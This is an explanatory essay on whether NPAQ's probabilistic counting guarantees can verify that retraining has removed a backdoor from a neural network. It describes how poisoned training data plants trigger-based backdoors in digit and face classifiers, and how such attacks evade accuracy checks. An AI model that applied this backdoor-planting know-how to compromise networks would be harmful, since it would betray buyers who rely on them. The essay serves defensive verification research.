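# Probabilistic soundness guarantees for neural networks and whether they can confirm that a backdoor has been removed

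## Backdoors, retraining and the claim that removal can be verified

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules written by a person. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove what such a program will do. Some verification methods estimate how often a network satisfies a given condition. They come with a probabilistic soundness guarantee, which is a theorem that bounds the error of the estimate and gives the confidence with which the bound holds. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these methods, a tool called NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier).

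Since 2020, several writers on computer security have claimed that NPAQ can confirm that a backdoor has been removed from a network. A backdoor, which many researchers call a "Trojan", is behaviour that somebody plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. The claim is plausible, and it would matter if true, because people routinely use networks trained by strangers. Whether it is true depends on what NPAQ guarantees and, less obviously, on what "removed" means.

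### A white square on handwritten digits

The usual small example starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. An image classifier takes the 784 brightness values and returns a label from 0 to 9. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the classifier is a function F_Θ, where Θ stands for its parameters, mainly the "weights" that fix how strongly one unit of the network influences the next. F_Θ(x) is a list of ten probabilities, and the label is the digit with the highest one. Training is a search for parameters that make the total error on a set of labelled examples small:

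Θ* = argmin_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ is its correct label, and L measures how far the prediction is from the label. The network learns whatever regularities in the data help reproduce the labels, without being given a description of what a 7 looks like. Anyone who can alter the data can therefore influence what the network learns.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, planted a simple backdoor in a digit classifier by altering its training data. They painted a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, the trigger, into the bottom-right corner of some training images of digits other than zero, and changed the labels of those images to 0, the target label. Then they trained the classifier on a mixture of altered and ordinary images. To measure the attack success rate, they stamped the square on test images of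 the digits one to nine and recorded the share that the classifier labelled 0. They excluded genuine zeros because a classifier should label those 0 even without a backdoor.

On MNIST, the attack success rate was between 98.6% and 100%, even at a poisoning rate of only 5%. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed within 1.15 percentage points of that of the same kind of classifier trained on clean data, and was very slightly higher in three of the nine poisoned MNIST runs.

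Khan and Abusaqer tested three older kinds of classifier (logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests), so their results do not cover neural networks. Neural networks can also be backdoored with little loss of accuracy on clean data. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) trained 450 networks on MNIST, half of them on data in which every zero had a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels and the label 9. The poisoned networks averaged 98.85% accuracy on clean images, against 99.02% for the unpoisoned networks, and the attack succeeded 99.92% of the time. In 2017, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger, in a corner that is always dark in genuine MNIST images. They tried all 90 ways of getting one digit classified as another, and the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of their ordinary network.

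These success rates do not all measure the same thing. Hossain and Oates wanted the network to classify zeros as nines, while Khan and Abusaqer wanted it to classify the other nine digits as zeros. An attack success rate applies only to a specific trigger, target label and set of images.

A backdoored network can classify ordinary inputs correctly and still misclassify those that contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues explain this by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies digits, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer lets the trigger detector override the digit classifier. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer has specified the architecture. But a large network has enough spare capacity for training on poisoned data to produce weights that do both jobs. In their poisoned digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters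 that appeared to detect only the trigger.

### Why a buyer would retrain, and what the accuracy test misses

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) describes a company that is building an access control system and needs a network that recognises faces. Training one takes time and hardware, so the company buys a finished network from a vendor. The vendor has trained it to recognise the company's staff, but also to identify one outsider, a spy, as somebody with access.

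The buyer would struggle to tell whether the network has a backdoor. It works on the pictures of staff they have, and they have neither the spy's picture nor any reason to think of it. They also have no clean copy of the network to compare it with, which is why they went to a vendor. Even a mistake they noticed would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because every network makes some mistakes.

If the vendor has not locked the weights, the buyer can continue the training. Benign retraining starts from the vendor's weights and trains further on only clean, correctly labelled data, in the hope of overwriting the association between trigger and target. It takes far fewer resources than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues retrained on at most 12,000 images, a fifth of the number of legitimate images used in the original training, and this cut the share of triggers that worked from about 99%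 to about 6%.

They could measure that drop because they had planted the backdoor themselves. An ordinary buyer would have to test the network on clean images, and a good score on such a test is almost no evidence that the backdoor has gone, because it is almost exactly as likely with a backdoor as without one. The network also scored well before retraining, when the backdoor was still there. On average, Hossain and Oates's poisoned networks made 17 more mistakes than their clean ones over 10,000 test images. A buyer could not measure that difference without knowing what the clean network would have scored. A larger set of clean images would not help, because none of them would contain the trigger.

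The attacker also designs the backdoor to pass this test. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer accepts a network only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed threshold, so the attacker's first aim is to ensure that the backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on clean data below that threshold.

### Finding a bad input and counting bad inputs

Any useful check must therefore concern inputs that carry the trigger. To verify a network, researchers write the behaviour they want to check as a property, a yes-or-no condition on inputs and outputs. In the example above, the property would be that the image has a white square in the bottom-right corner and the network labels it 0.

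Most early work on verifying networks checked whether any input meets a given condition. Baluta and colleagues call this qualitative verification, and contrast it with quantitative verification, which measures how many inputs do. Their paper illustrates the difference with a toy network that has three inputs, each on or off, and one output, 0 or 1. The trigger is that the third input is on, and the attacker wants the output 0. Four of the eight possible inputs carry the trigger. The original network gives 0 on one of these four, and after the attacker sets a single weight to zero, it gives 0 on two. A search for a triggered input that gives 0 succeeds on both networks, so it can't distinguish them, but counting such inputs shows that their number has doubled.

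Real classifiers resemble the toy example in this respect. A network without a backdoor should still label a genuine handwritten zero as 0 when the white square is stamped on it, so an input that meets the condition exists. Even if zeros are excluded, such a network will still mislabel some stamped scrawl as 0. Baluta and colleagues make the general point that training is a random process, and that the existence of some inputs with an unwanted output is unsurprising. They ask whether there are enough of these inputs to be meaningful.

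If a sound method searches for a single bad input and finds none, then none exists. This is an advantage over counting, since a small count still leaves some bad inputs in place. Counting is also hard to do by brute force. Once the square has fixed nine of the 784 pixels, 775 remain, and even if each could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have 234 digits. NPAQ avoids enumerating them by turning the network into a logical formula and estimating how many solutions the formula has, which it can do for networks whose weights are all −1 or +1.

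### Where the removal claim comes from

In *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020), Liu, Mondal and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks and defences. They write that NPAQ can provably verify that retraining removes the backdoor.

The same idea appears in an attack paper from that year, *Blackbox Trojanising of Deep Learning Models*. Pan (2020) lists existing protections and says that NPAQ's measurement can be used to verify that the backdoor is gone after retraining on benign data. Pan's own attack adds a layer after a finished classifier. The layer at first passes every label through unchanged, and the attack later makes it malicious by altering a few weights. No pattern in the input triggers it. Pan warns that the listed protections would miss such a network while it is still harmless.

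Two years later, Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022) repeated the claim in a milder form in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*. They write that a user who finds a backdoor can retrain on benign samples and "check whether the removal is successful by applying NPAC" (a misspelling of NPAQ). The survey later reports an objection to retraining on clean images, which is that they may hardly activate the neurons that hold the backdoor, so retraining would leave those neurons mostly unchanged.

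In these passages, Pan credits the tool to Baluta and colleagues, as do Wang and colleagues, but neither source cites an experiment in which anyone carried out the check. The NPAQ paper contains no such experiment. Its three applications are robustness to slightly altered inputs, fairness, and the effectiveness of backdoor attacks, and the June 2019 preprint by Baluta and colleagues has the same three. For backdoors, they measure how well an attack has worked, and they even suggest that attackers could maximise the count. They retrain some networks to harden them against altered inputs and others to insert the backdoor, but they never try to remove a backdoor from a network and then count again.

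So the claim is an inference about what NPAQ could do, though repetition has made it look like a report of what it has done. The inference could still be true. The implied procedure is to count the trigger-carrying inputs that receive the target label, retrain the network, count again, and check whether the number has fallen sharply. The mathematics allows the tool to be run on a retrained network. But the backdoor condition that Baluta and colleagues wrote down requires someone to specify the trigger's pixels, their position and the target label, and in the story of the buyer and the vendor, only the vendor can do so.

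### Three things "removed" can mean

In the modest sense, a backdoor has been removed when its known trigger works no better than it would against a network that never had the backdoor. For example, the network classifies a 7 stamped with the white square as a 7. Some errors may remain, because a patch can cause errors in a clean network too. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on pictures of traffic signs, the accuracy of their clean network fell from 90% to 82%.

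A buyer who does not know the trigger needs a stronger guarantee, that no trigger of a stated kind works. The kind might be "any patch of 3 by 3 pixels, anywhere in the image, for any target label". If each pixel of the patch can only be black or white, there are 512 patterns, 676 positions and ten possible targets, or about 3.5 million combinations to rule out. With 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10²¹ patterns alone. The guarantee covers only the stated kind. In their 2017 experiments, Liu and colleagues used images of the digit 4 in printed computer fonts as triggers, which a proof about small patches would not cover.

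The most ambitious meaning of removal is that the network behaves as though nobody had ever poisoned it. Gu and colleagues define a backdoor by a similar comparison, in which the malicious network gives a different answer from an honestly trained one on inputs with the trigger. NPAQ could in principle express this test, since the paper's first example counts the inputs on which two networks disagree. But the buyer has no honestly trained network to compare against, and would use that network instead if they had one. Two honestly trained networks will not agree on every input either, so the test has to allow for some difference.

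These three meanings cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. A network with no trace of a planted backdoor could still fail the test for patches, because, as Hossain and Oates note, researchers have found small pixel patterns that disrupt most image classifiers even though nobody planted them. A network could also pass the test for patches while keeping a backdoor of another shape. Pan and Wang and colleagues do not specify which meaning they intend. The backdoor condition in the NPAQ paper covers one trigger in one place and one target label, so it fits only the modest meaning.

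## What the guarantee promises and where the probability comes from

To test for removal in the modest sense, a user of NPAQ has to state the backdoor condition precisely enough for a program to count the inputs that meet it. Baluta and colleagues define a property over a set of networks f₁, …, fₘ, in which network fᵢ turns an input xᵢ into an output yᵢ. The property P is a yes-or-no function of all these inputs and outputs, and NPAQ counts the solutions of the formula

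φ(x, y) = (y₁ = f₁(x₁)) ∧ … ∧ (yₘ = fₘ(xₘ)) ∧ P(x, y)

where ∧ means "and". Each output has to be the one that the network really computes, so choosing the inputs settles everything else, and the number of solutions is simply the number of inputs for which P holds. That number is the count. A backdoor property, such as the one for the white square, usually concerns only one network.

### A count small enough to do by hand

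The toy network from the NPAQ paper has five units between its three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and its output. One unit, v₁, is on when at least two inputs are on, and the other four are on when at least one input is on. The original network, f, outputs 1 if all five units are on and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 exactly when at least two inputs are on. The trigger is x₃ = 1 and the target output is 0.

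Baluta and colleagues alter this network in two ways. For f₁, the attacker sets nine weights to zero, cutting three of the four less demanding units off from the inputs, and those three units then stay on permanently. For f₂, the attacker sets only one weight to zero, the one between x₂ and v₁, so that v₁ now needs both x₁ and x₃. These are the outputs for the four inputs that carry the trigger:

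| x₁, x₂, x₃ | f | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count of inputs with output 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(The paper's own table gives 0 for f on the input 1, 1, 0, where the rules above give 1. That input lacks the trigger, so it does not change the count.)

Nine of f₁'s weights differ from those of f, but the two networks give the same outputs. They therefore have the same count, which depends only on a network's outputs. In f₂, the output for the input 0, 1, 1 has changed to the target, and the trigger share has risen from 25% to 50%.

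The untouched network has a count of 1, because 0 is the right answer for an input with only x₃ on. A repair of f₂ should therefore bring the count back to 1. A count of zero would mean the repair had introduced a new mistake.

### The bound on the estimate

For images, nobody can list the inputs like this, so NPAQ returns an estimate. Its guarantee has two parameters, ε for the error and δ for the risk that the error is larger:

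Pr[ count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) · count ] ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee. NPAQ uses ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default. With these values, if the true count is 9,000, the estimate lies between 5,000 and 16,200 with probability at least 80%.

The error is relative, so the same factor of 1.8 applies whether half of the triggered inputs reach the target or one in a billion does. The margin is also wide. In the toy example, the bound permits estimates from 0.56 to 1.8 for a count of 1, and from 1.11 to 3.6 for a count of 2. An estimate of 1.5 would be consistent with both, so the original network and f₂ could not be distinguished by the bound alone.

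### Inputs, random bits and training runs

The probability in "with a probability of at least 80%" could refer to at least three sources of randomness, but the bound covers only one of them.

NPAQ estimates the probability that a triggered input, drawn at random, receives the target label. This is the number of triggered inputs that receive that label divided by the number of possible triggered inputs. It is fixed for a given network and trigger and does not depend on δ, so the random draw of inputs is not the source of the guarantee's probability. NPAQ weights all inputs equally, so an image of pure static counts as much as a handwritten 7. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting as a future extension.

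The probability δ comes from the random choices that the counting program makes while it runs. The program randomly divides the solutions into many small groups, counts one group and scales up. Another run on the same network may therefore give a different estimate, and each run's estimate falls outside the permitted range with probability at most δ. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) explains that the program takes the median of several rounds to bring the error probability down to the δ that the user asked for. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes a trustworthy source of random bits. A confidence of 80% describes how reliable the counting is, not the share of networks on which retraining works or the chance that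 the backdoor has gone.

Training is random too. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. This randomness is a common argument for quantitative verification. Baluta and colleagues use it, as do Mangal, Nori and Orso, who argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that a randomly trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. But the probability they propose to measure is over the inputs of one trained network, so it doesn't include the randomness of training.

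In the NPAQ definition, "a set of networks" means a short list of particular networks that one property relates to each other, such as a network before and after retraining. Their weights are constants in φ. The formula has no variable for the seed or the order of the training images, so it cannot express a statement about all the networks that retraining might have produced.

These networks can differ a lot. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they also measured the share of 100 test images for which a verifier could prove that no tiny change to the pixels alters the label. At one size of change, this share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

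For backdoors the evidence is more mixed. In experiments on planting backdoors, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports attack success rates over five seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The rate varied by less than half a percentage point for three attacks, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for a fourth, WaNet. On removing backdoors, *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found noticeable variability when it repeated experiments with the same attack, and it recommends that researchers report repeated runs.

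A count on one network is the right kind of evidence for a buyer who has retrained that network and will use it, because the buyer doesn't need to know about any other. But the claim in the surveys seems to be that retraining as a procedure removes backdoors, and a count on one network is almost no evidence about whether the next retraining will work.

### What a guarantee over training runs would need

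The simplest such guarantee comes from repeating the retraining. Suppose a share q of all possible retrainings of a network would leave its backdoor working. The probability that n independent retrainings all remove the backdoor is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 5% or more, the probability of 59 successes in a row would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So 59 retrainings without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of retrainings fail. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% fail takes 299 retrainings without a failure. A single before-and-after count could show at most one successful retraining, which gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% fail.

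Each of the 59 networks also needs a separate check. At NPAQ's default δ, about a dozen of the 59 estimates could be wrong on average. To keep the chance of even one wrong estimate to 1%, δ would have to be about 0.00017. The result would still cover only retrainings of that one network by that one method. It could not extend to backdoored networks in general, because an attacker chooses the network rather than drawing it at random.

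*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) gives a guarantee of this form for a different purpose. In its example, a bank tells a rejected applicant what to change in order to get a loan, and the advice should still hold if the bank retrains its model before the applicant comes back. The paper's method, BetaRCE, trains a number of complete new models, for instance with other seeds or slightly different data, and counts how many would now approve the applicant. From this count it computes, at a chosen confidence level, a lower limit on the share of all such models that would approve the applicant. The calculation is Bayesian and starts from a standard prior distribution for an unknown proportion. Because of that prior, 38 unanimous models, rather than 59, are enough for 95% confidence in a share of at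 least 95%. The method does not depend on loans, and one could replace "approves the applicant" with "has a low trigger share".

Other work avoids repeated training by proving a property of every network whose weights lie in a given region. *NNV3* (2026) certifies classifiers whose weights may each be slightly off, for example because of rounding. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) computes an interval for each weight at every training step, containing every value the weight could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking safety for all permitted weights can be as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, even when each stored weight is used by at most two connections.

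Benign retraining is also a large change compared with the regions that these proofs can handle. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, study a watermark that is itself a backdoor, which the owner plants to recognise stolen copies and wants to survive retraining. For one CIFAR-10 network, they certified that the trigger would still work on at least 51% of the trigger images as long as the weights moved by a total distance of no more than 1. This certificate applies to the median result over many copies of the network with random noise in their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate moved the weights by 2.85 in the first pass over the data. It left the certified region about a third of the way through that pass, and beyond that point the certificate does not show whether the trigger still works.

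The probability can also come from a distribution over changes to the network's weights. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) gives a high-probability guarantee for changes it calls "naturally-occurring" and proves that no such guarantee is possible for targeted changes. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) instead lets each weight vary within a fixed interval, and shows that neither this class of changes nor the naturally-occurring class contains the other. A guarantee for small random changes to the weights therefore does not apply to retraining.

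Bayesian neural networks fit the idea of a population most naturally, since training them produces a probability distribution over weights rather than a single set. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws networks from this distribution, formally verifies each one, and estimates the share that pass, with a bound on the error. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) computes a guaranteed lower bound on that share, and *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds an upper bound. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) tightens the lower bound by growing a box around each sampled set of weights as long as every network in the box passes, then adding up the probability of the boxes. Related work, including *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*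 (2020), bounds the average error of a network drawn from such a distribution.

These guarantees do cover many networks, but the networks are drawn from a distribution computed by the Bayesian method. A buyer who retrains an ordinary network does not draw from that distribution. None of these works tests whether retraining removes a backdoor, so the 59 retrainings remain the most direct way to find out.

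### Comparing the count before and after retraining

For a single retrained network, the implied test is to compare two estimates. Let B be the true count before retraining and A the true count after it, and let b and a be NPAQ's estimates. The worst case for the user is that b is too high and a is too low. The guarantee limits both errors: B is at least b / (1 + ε), and A is at most (1 + ε) · a. Dividing one by the other gives

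A / B ≤ (1 + ε)² · a / b

Each limit fails with a probability of at most δ, so both hold with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ.

At the default settings, (1 + ε)² is 3.24 and 1 − 2δ is 60%. The user can certify that the count has fallen at all only if the new estimate is below 1/3.24, or 31%, of the old one, and then with only 60% confidence. If the estimated trigger share drops from 40% to 15%, the true share could still have risen by a fifth. To certify that the count has at least halved, the user needs a new estimate that is no more than about 15% of the old one.

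The same rule applies when comparing the retrained network with a clean one, as removal in the modest sense requires. If both get identical estimates, the retrained network could still have up to 3.24 times as many bad inputs as the clean one.

Tighter settings help but take longer. Baluta and colleagues timed NPAQ at several settings on a small network that predicts income from 66 yes-or-no inputs. The last column below gives their time for one of the queries, about marital status. A comparison would need two such counts.

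| ε | δ | A fall is certain if the new estimate is below | Confidence in the comparison | Hours for one count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% of the old | 60% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 44% of the old | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 83% of the old | 60% | 8.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 83% of the old | 90% | 22.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 83% of the old | 98% | over 24 (stopped) |

"Certain" here means certain if both bounds hold. In these tests, the estimates at ε = 0.8 were within about 10% of those at ε = 0.1. NPAQ is therefore probably much more accurate than it guarantees, and a user might reasonably believe that a fall is real even when the rule does not certify it. That belief would rest on experience with three queries rather than on the theorem.

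Retraining several times and keeping the network with the lowest estimate weakens the guarantee further. With k estimates, the chance that at least one is outside its range can be as high as k times δ. At the default setting, five estimates are enough to leave no joint guarantee.

Because a property can be defined over several networks, one formula can hold both the original network and the retrained one. Baluta and colleagues do not use this comparison, but it can certify moderate falls in the share of triggered inputs given the target label that two separate counts cannot. One count covers the triggered inputs that retraining repaired, meaning those that got the target label before and get another label now. The other covers the inputs that it newly broke. The fall in the share is exactly the first number minus the second. If, as before, the share drops from 40% to 15%, the estimates might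 be 26% repaired and 1% broken. At the default settings, the true figures would then be at least 14.4% repaired and at most 1.8% broken, so the share fell by at least 12.6 percentage points. The confidence is still 60%, and each formula is about twice as large because it has to hold two networks.

### When the count is zero

If the true count is zero, both ends of the permitted range are zero for any ε, so the bound holds only if the estimate is also zero. Absolute error bounds, the kind that sampling usually gives, don't have this property, because a rate within one percentage point of zero can still include an enormous number of bad inputs.

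In practice, chance plays no part when the count is small. As Tan and colleagues describe, the counter first searches for solutions to the whole formula, up to a threshold that is 73 at the default settings. If the solver, the program that does the searching, finds fewer and proves that there are no others, the counter returns the exact number before making any random choice. The toy counts of 1 and 2 would therefore be exact. If the solver proves that there are no solutions at all, it has proved that no input with that trigger gets the target label. This means NPAQ can certify a fall to zero, or to any other count below the threshold, without any allowance for ε or δ.

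But δ does not cover errors in the software. Tan and colleagues found a bug in the solver that the counter relies on. The developers had introduced the bug while building BIRD, the version of the counting system that NPAQ uses. Tan and colleagues fixed it and wrote a separate checker that confirms each result from a certificate. Within its time and memory limits, the checker confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 counts.

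The formula also has to match the network that people run. In the toy network, unit v₁ switches on when the number of active inputs reaches 1.065. The encoding rounds this up to 2, which is harmless because the number of active inputs is always whole. But computers store such thresholds with small rounding errors, so if a threshold is very close to a whole number, the formula and the running network could differ on whether the unit switches on. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose errors of this sort in neural network verification tools, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

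## How NPAQ counts the inputs that satisfy a property

The formula φ combines a network with a property, but it contains arithmetic with real numbers, and the programs that count solutions work on variables that are either true or false. Baluta and colleagues therefore translate the formula in two steps. They first turn each unit of the network into a threshold constraint, such as "at least two of these three inputs are on", and then turn these constraints into the standard format for logical formulas. A general-purpose counter called ApproxMC then estimates the number of solutions. Both translations preserve the count, so the error that ε and δ describe comes entirely from the counter.

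### From a unit to a threshold

In a binarized neural network, the weights and the values passed between layers are all −1 or +1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant bias, then applies batch normalization, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by α and adds γ. The unit outputs +1 if the result is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The bias and the four normalization parameters can be any real numbers, but they are fixed after training.

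The NPAQ paper works through unit v₁ of the toy network. Its three weights are all +1, its bias is −2.0, and its other parameters are μ = −0.37, σ = 1.0, α = 0.8 and γ = 2.0. The unit is therefore on when

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.0 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2.0 ≥ 0

Moving the constants to the right gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. The inputs here are −1 or +1. To get variables that are 0 or 1, Baluta and colleagues replace each xᵢ with 2bᵢ − 1:

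2(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − 3 ≥ −0.87, so b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065

Rounding up gives b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 2, which holds when at least two of the three inputs are on. The integer threshold 2 replaces the five real-valued parameters.

An input with weight −1 counts towards the threshold when it is off. For example, in the altered toy network f₁ from the preprint by Baluta and colleagues, unit v₅ is on when at least one of three conditions holds: x₁ is off, x₂ is off, or x₃ is on. Only the input 1, 1, 0 switches it off, which is why the paper's table shows 0 for that input.

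The last layer computes a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. NPAQ's encoding compares the scores in pairs. Each comparison is again a threshold constraint, and any unit with the same weight for both labels cancels out. A label is the output if it passes all its comparisons.

### Clauses and helper variables

ApproxMC needs its input in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A formula in this form is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a set of variables, some of them possibly negated, joined by "or". "At least two of a, b and c" becomes

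(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c)

where ∨ means "or". If two of the variables were off, the clause containing those two would be false.

This recipe produces too many clauses for larger units. "At least 50 of 100" would need a clause for every possible set of 51 inputs, or about 10²⁹ clauses. Encoders avoid this by adding helper variables, which hold intermediate results. NPAQ uses cardinality networks, which are sorting circuits written as clauses. The circuit puts the inputs that are on first, so "at least c" is true exactly when position c is on. For a unit with n inputs, the number of clauses and helper variables grows in proportion to n · log² c.

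The helper variables can make the count too high. The smallest sorting circuit, the 2-comparator, has two inputs and two outputs. For the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, which is unit v₁ in the altered network f₂, output y₁ stands for "at least one is on" and y₂ for "both are on". The encoding requires y₂ to be true, and y₂ can only be true if both inputs are on. The clauses stop y₁ from being true when both inputs are off but don't force it to be true when they are on, so y₁ can take either value. The formula therefore has two solutions, although only one assignment of x₁ and x₃ meets the constraint.

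Inputs can have different numbers of solutions, so dividing by two would not correct the count in general. Suppose the same circuit encodes "at least one of x₁ and x₃ is on" by requiring y₁. Three inputs meet this condition. If only one of x₁ and x₃ is on, y₂ must be false, so each of those two inputs has one solution. If both are on, y₂ can be true or false, so that input has two. The formula therefore has four solutions for three inputs. With 20 free helper variables, a single input would have more than a million solutions.

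For someone who only wants to know whether a bad input exists, none of this matters. The encoding is equisatisfiable with the original constraint, which means that one has a solution exactly when the other does. Counting needs a stronger relation, which Baluta and colleagues call equicardinality. Take a formula φ over a set of variables t, and an encoding ψ over a larger set u that contains t. Then φ is equicardinal to ψ if:

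(a) every solution of φ can be extended to a solution of ψ by choosing suitable values for the extra variables, and

(b) every solution of ψ, cut down to the variables in t, is a solution of φ.

The count-preservation lemma, |R(ψ)↓t| = |R(φ)|, follows almost immediately from conditions (a) and (b). Here R is the set of solutions, and ↓t means keeping only the values of the variables in t and merging duplicates. Condition (a) ensures that no solution of φ is missing, and condition (b) ensures that no false one appears. In the 2-comparator example, the two solutions agree on x₁ and x₃, so they merge into one, which is the correct count. Counting solutions this way is called projected model counting, and ApproxMC can do it directly.

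A network has hundreds of units, so the relation must also hold when their encodings are joined. By the composition lemma, if φ₁ is equicardinal to ψ₁ and φ₂ to ψ₂, then φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is equicardinal to ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂, as long as the two encodings share the original variables and no others. If both used the same helper variable h, then for some input h might have to be true in one encoding and false in the other. The joint formula would then exclude that input, even though it satisfies both original constraints.

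The inputs determine the values of all the network's units, so NPAQ counts over the input variables only.

### Cutting the solutions into cells

A SAT solver finds a solution to a formula in CNF or proves that none exists. It can list solutions one at a time by excluding each one it finds and searching again, but listing 10²⁸ of them would take too long. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, which lists only a small random part of the solutions and scales up the count to estimate the total.

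The random part comes from parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. The program flips a coin for each input variable to decide whether to include it, then flips once more to decide whether an odd or even number of the included variables must be on. Any given solution meets such a constraint with probability one half, and Tan and colleagues explain that the outcomes for any two different solutions are independent. One constraint therefore keeps about half the solutions, and m constraints divide the solutions into 2ᵐ cells of roughly equal size.

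Suppose that 9,000 inputs satisfy a property. At the default ε of 0.8, the solver stops after listing about 73 solutions in a cell, and the program then tries smaller cells. Six constraints produce 64 cells with about 141 solutions each, so the chosen cell would probably hold too many. Seven produce 128 cells with about 70 each. If the solver finds 66 solutions in the chosen cell and proves that there are no more, the estimate is 66 × 128 = 8,448. Another round, with new random constraints, might find too many solutions at seven constraints and 38 at eight, for an estimate of 38 × 256 = 9,728. A third might give 61 × 128 = 7,808. The program returns the median, here 8,448.

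The independence of pairs limits the error. It implies that the variance of the number of solutions in a cell is no larger than the average, so with an average of 70, a typical deviation is at most about 8. With 128 cells, the estimate falls below the permitted range of 5,000 to 16,200 only if the counted cell has 39 solutions or fewer. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of large deviations, shows that a cell has so few solutions at most about 7% of the time.

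Repetition then raises the confidence quickly. If each round had a 20% chance of being outside the range, the median of nine rounds could be outside it only if at least five rounds were, which has a probability of about 2%. According to *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017), the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. The same paper describes a later version of ApproxMC that finds the right number of constraints faster. The original could need solver calls in proportion to the number of variables, but the later version needs only about the logarithm of that number. For 96 free pixels, the original could take up to 95 steps, and the later version takes about seven.

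*Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) points out that each parity constraint contains half the variables on average and that long constraints slow the solver down. For 96 pixels, the average is 48 variables. Writing a parity constraint on 48 variables directly as clauses would take 2⁴⁷ clauses, so ApproxMC relies on a solver that handles parity constraints natively. The 2020 paper also constructs shorter constraints and proves that the guarantee still holds with them.

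### What the hardness theorem rules out

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting the inputs for which a binarized network satisfies a property is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is one where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

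The proof reverses NPAQ's translation by turning any CNF formula into a binarized network that computes it. Each clause becomes a unit that is on when at least one of its inputs is on, and a final unit is on when all the clause units are on. The network therefore outputs 1 for exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. A fast method for counting those inputs would also count the solutions of any CNF formula quickly, a problem known to be as hard as any in #P.

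The theorem makes it very unlikely that an exact counter could be fast on every binarized network. It also implies that a fast method for estimating the count within a relative error bound could decide whether any formula has a solution, because such a bound allows an estimate of zero only when the count is zero. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no such method exists unless NP = RP. Few computer scientists expect this equality to hold, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every NP problem.

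NPAQ is compatible with the theorem because it uses a SAT solver for the hard part, and the solver can take exponential time. ε and δ therefore bound the error of any answer NPAQ returns, but nothing bounds how long it takes to return one. Under the theorem, a counter could still be fast on particular networks, possibly including all the ones people want to check. Experiments are needed to find out how often NPAQ finishes.

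### Networks and running times in 2019

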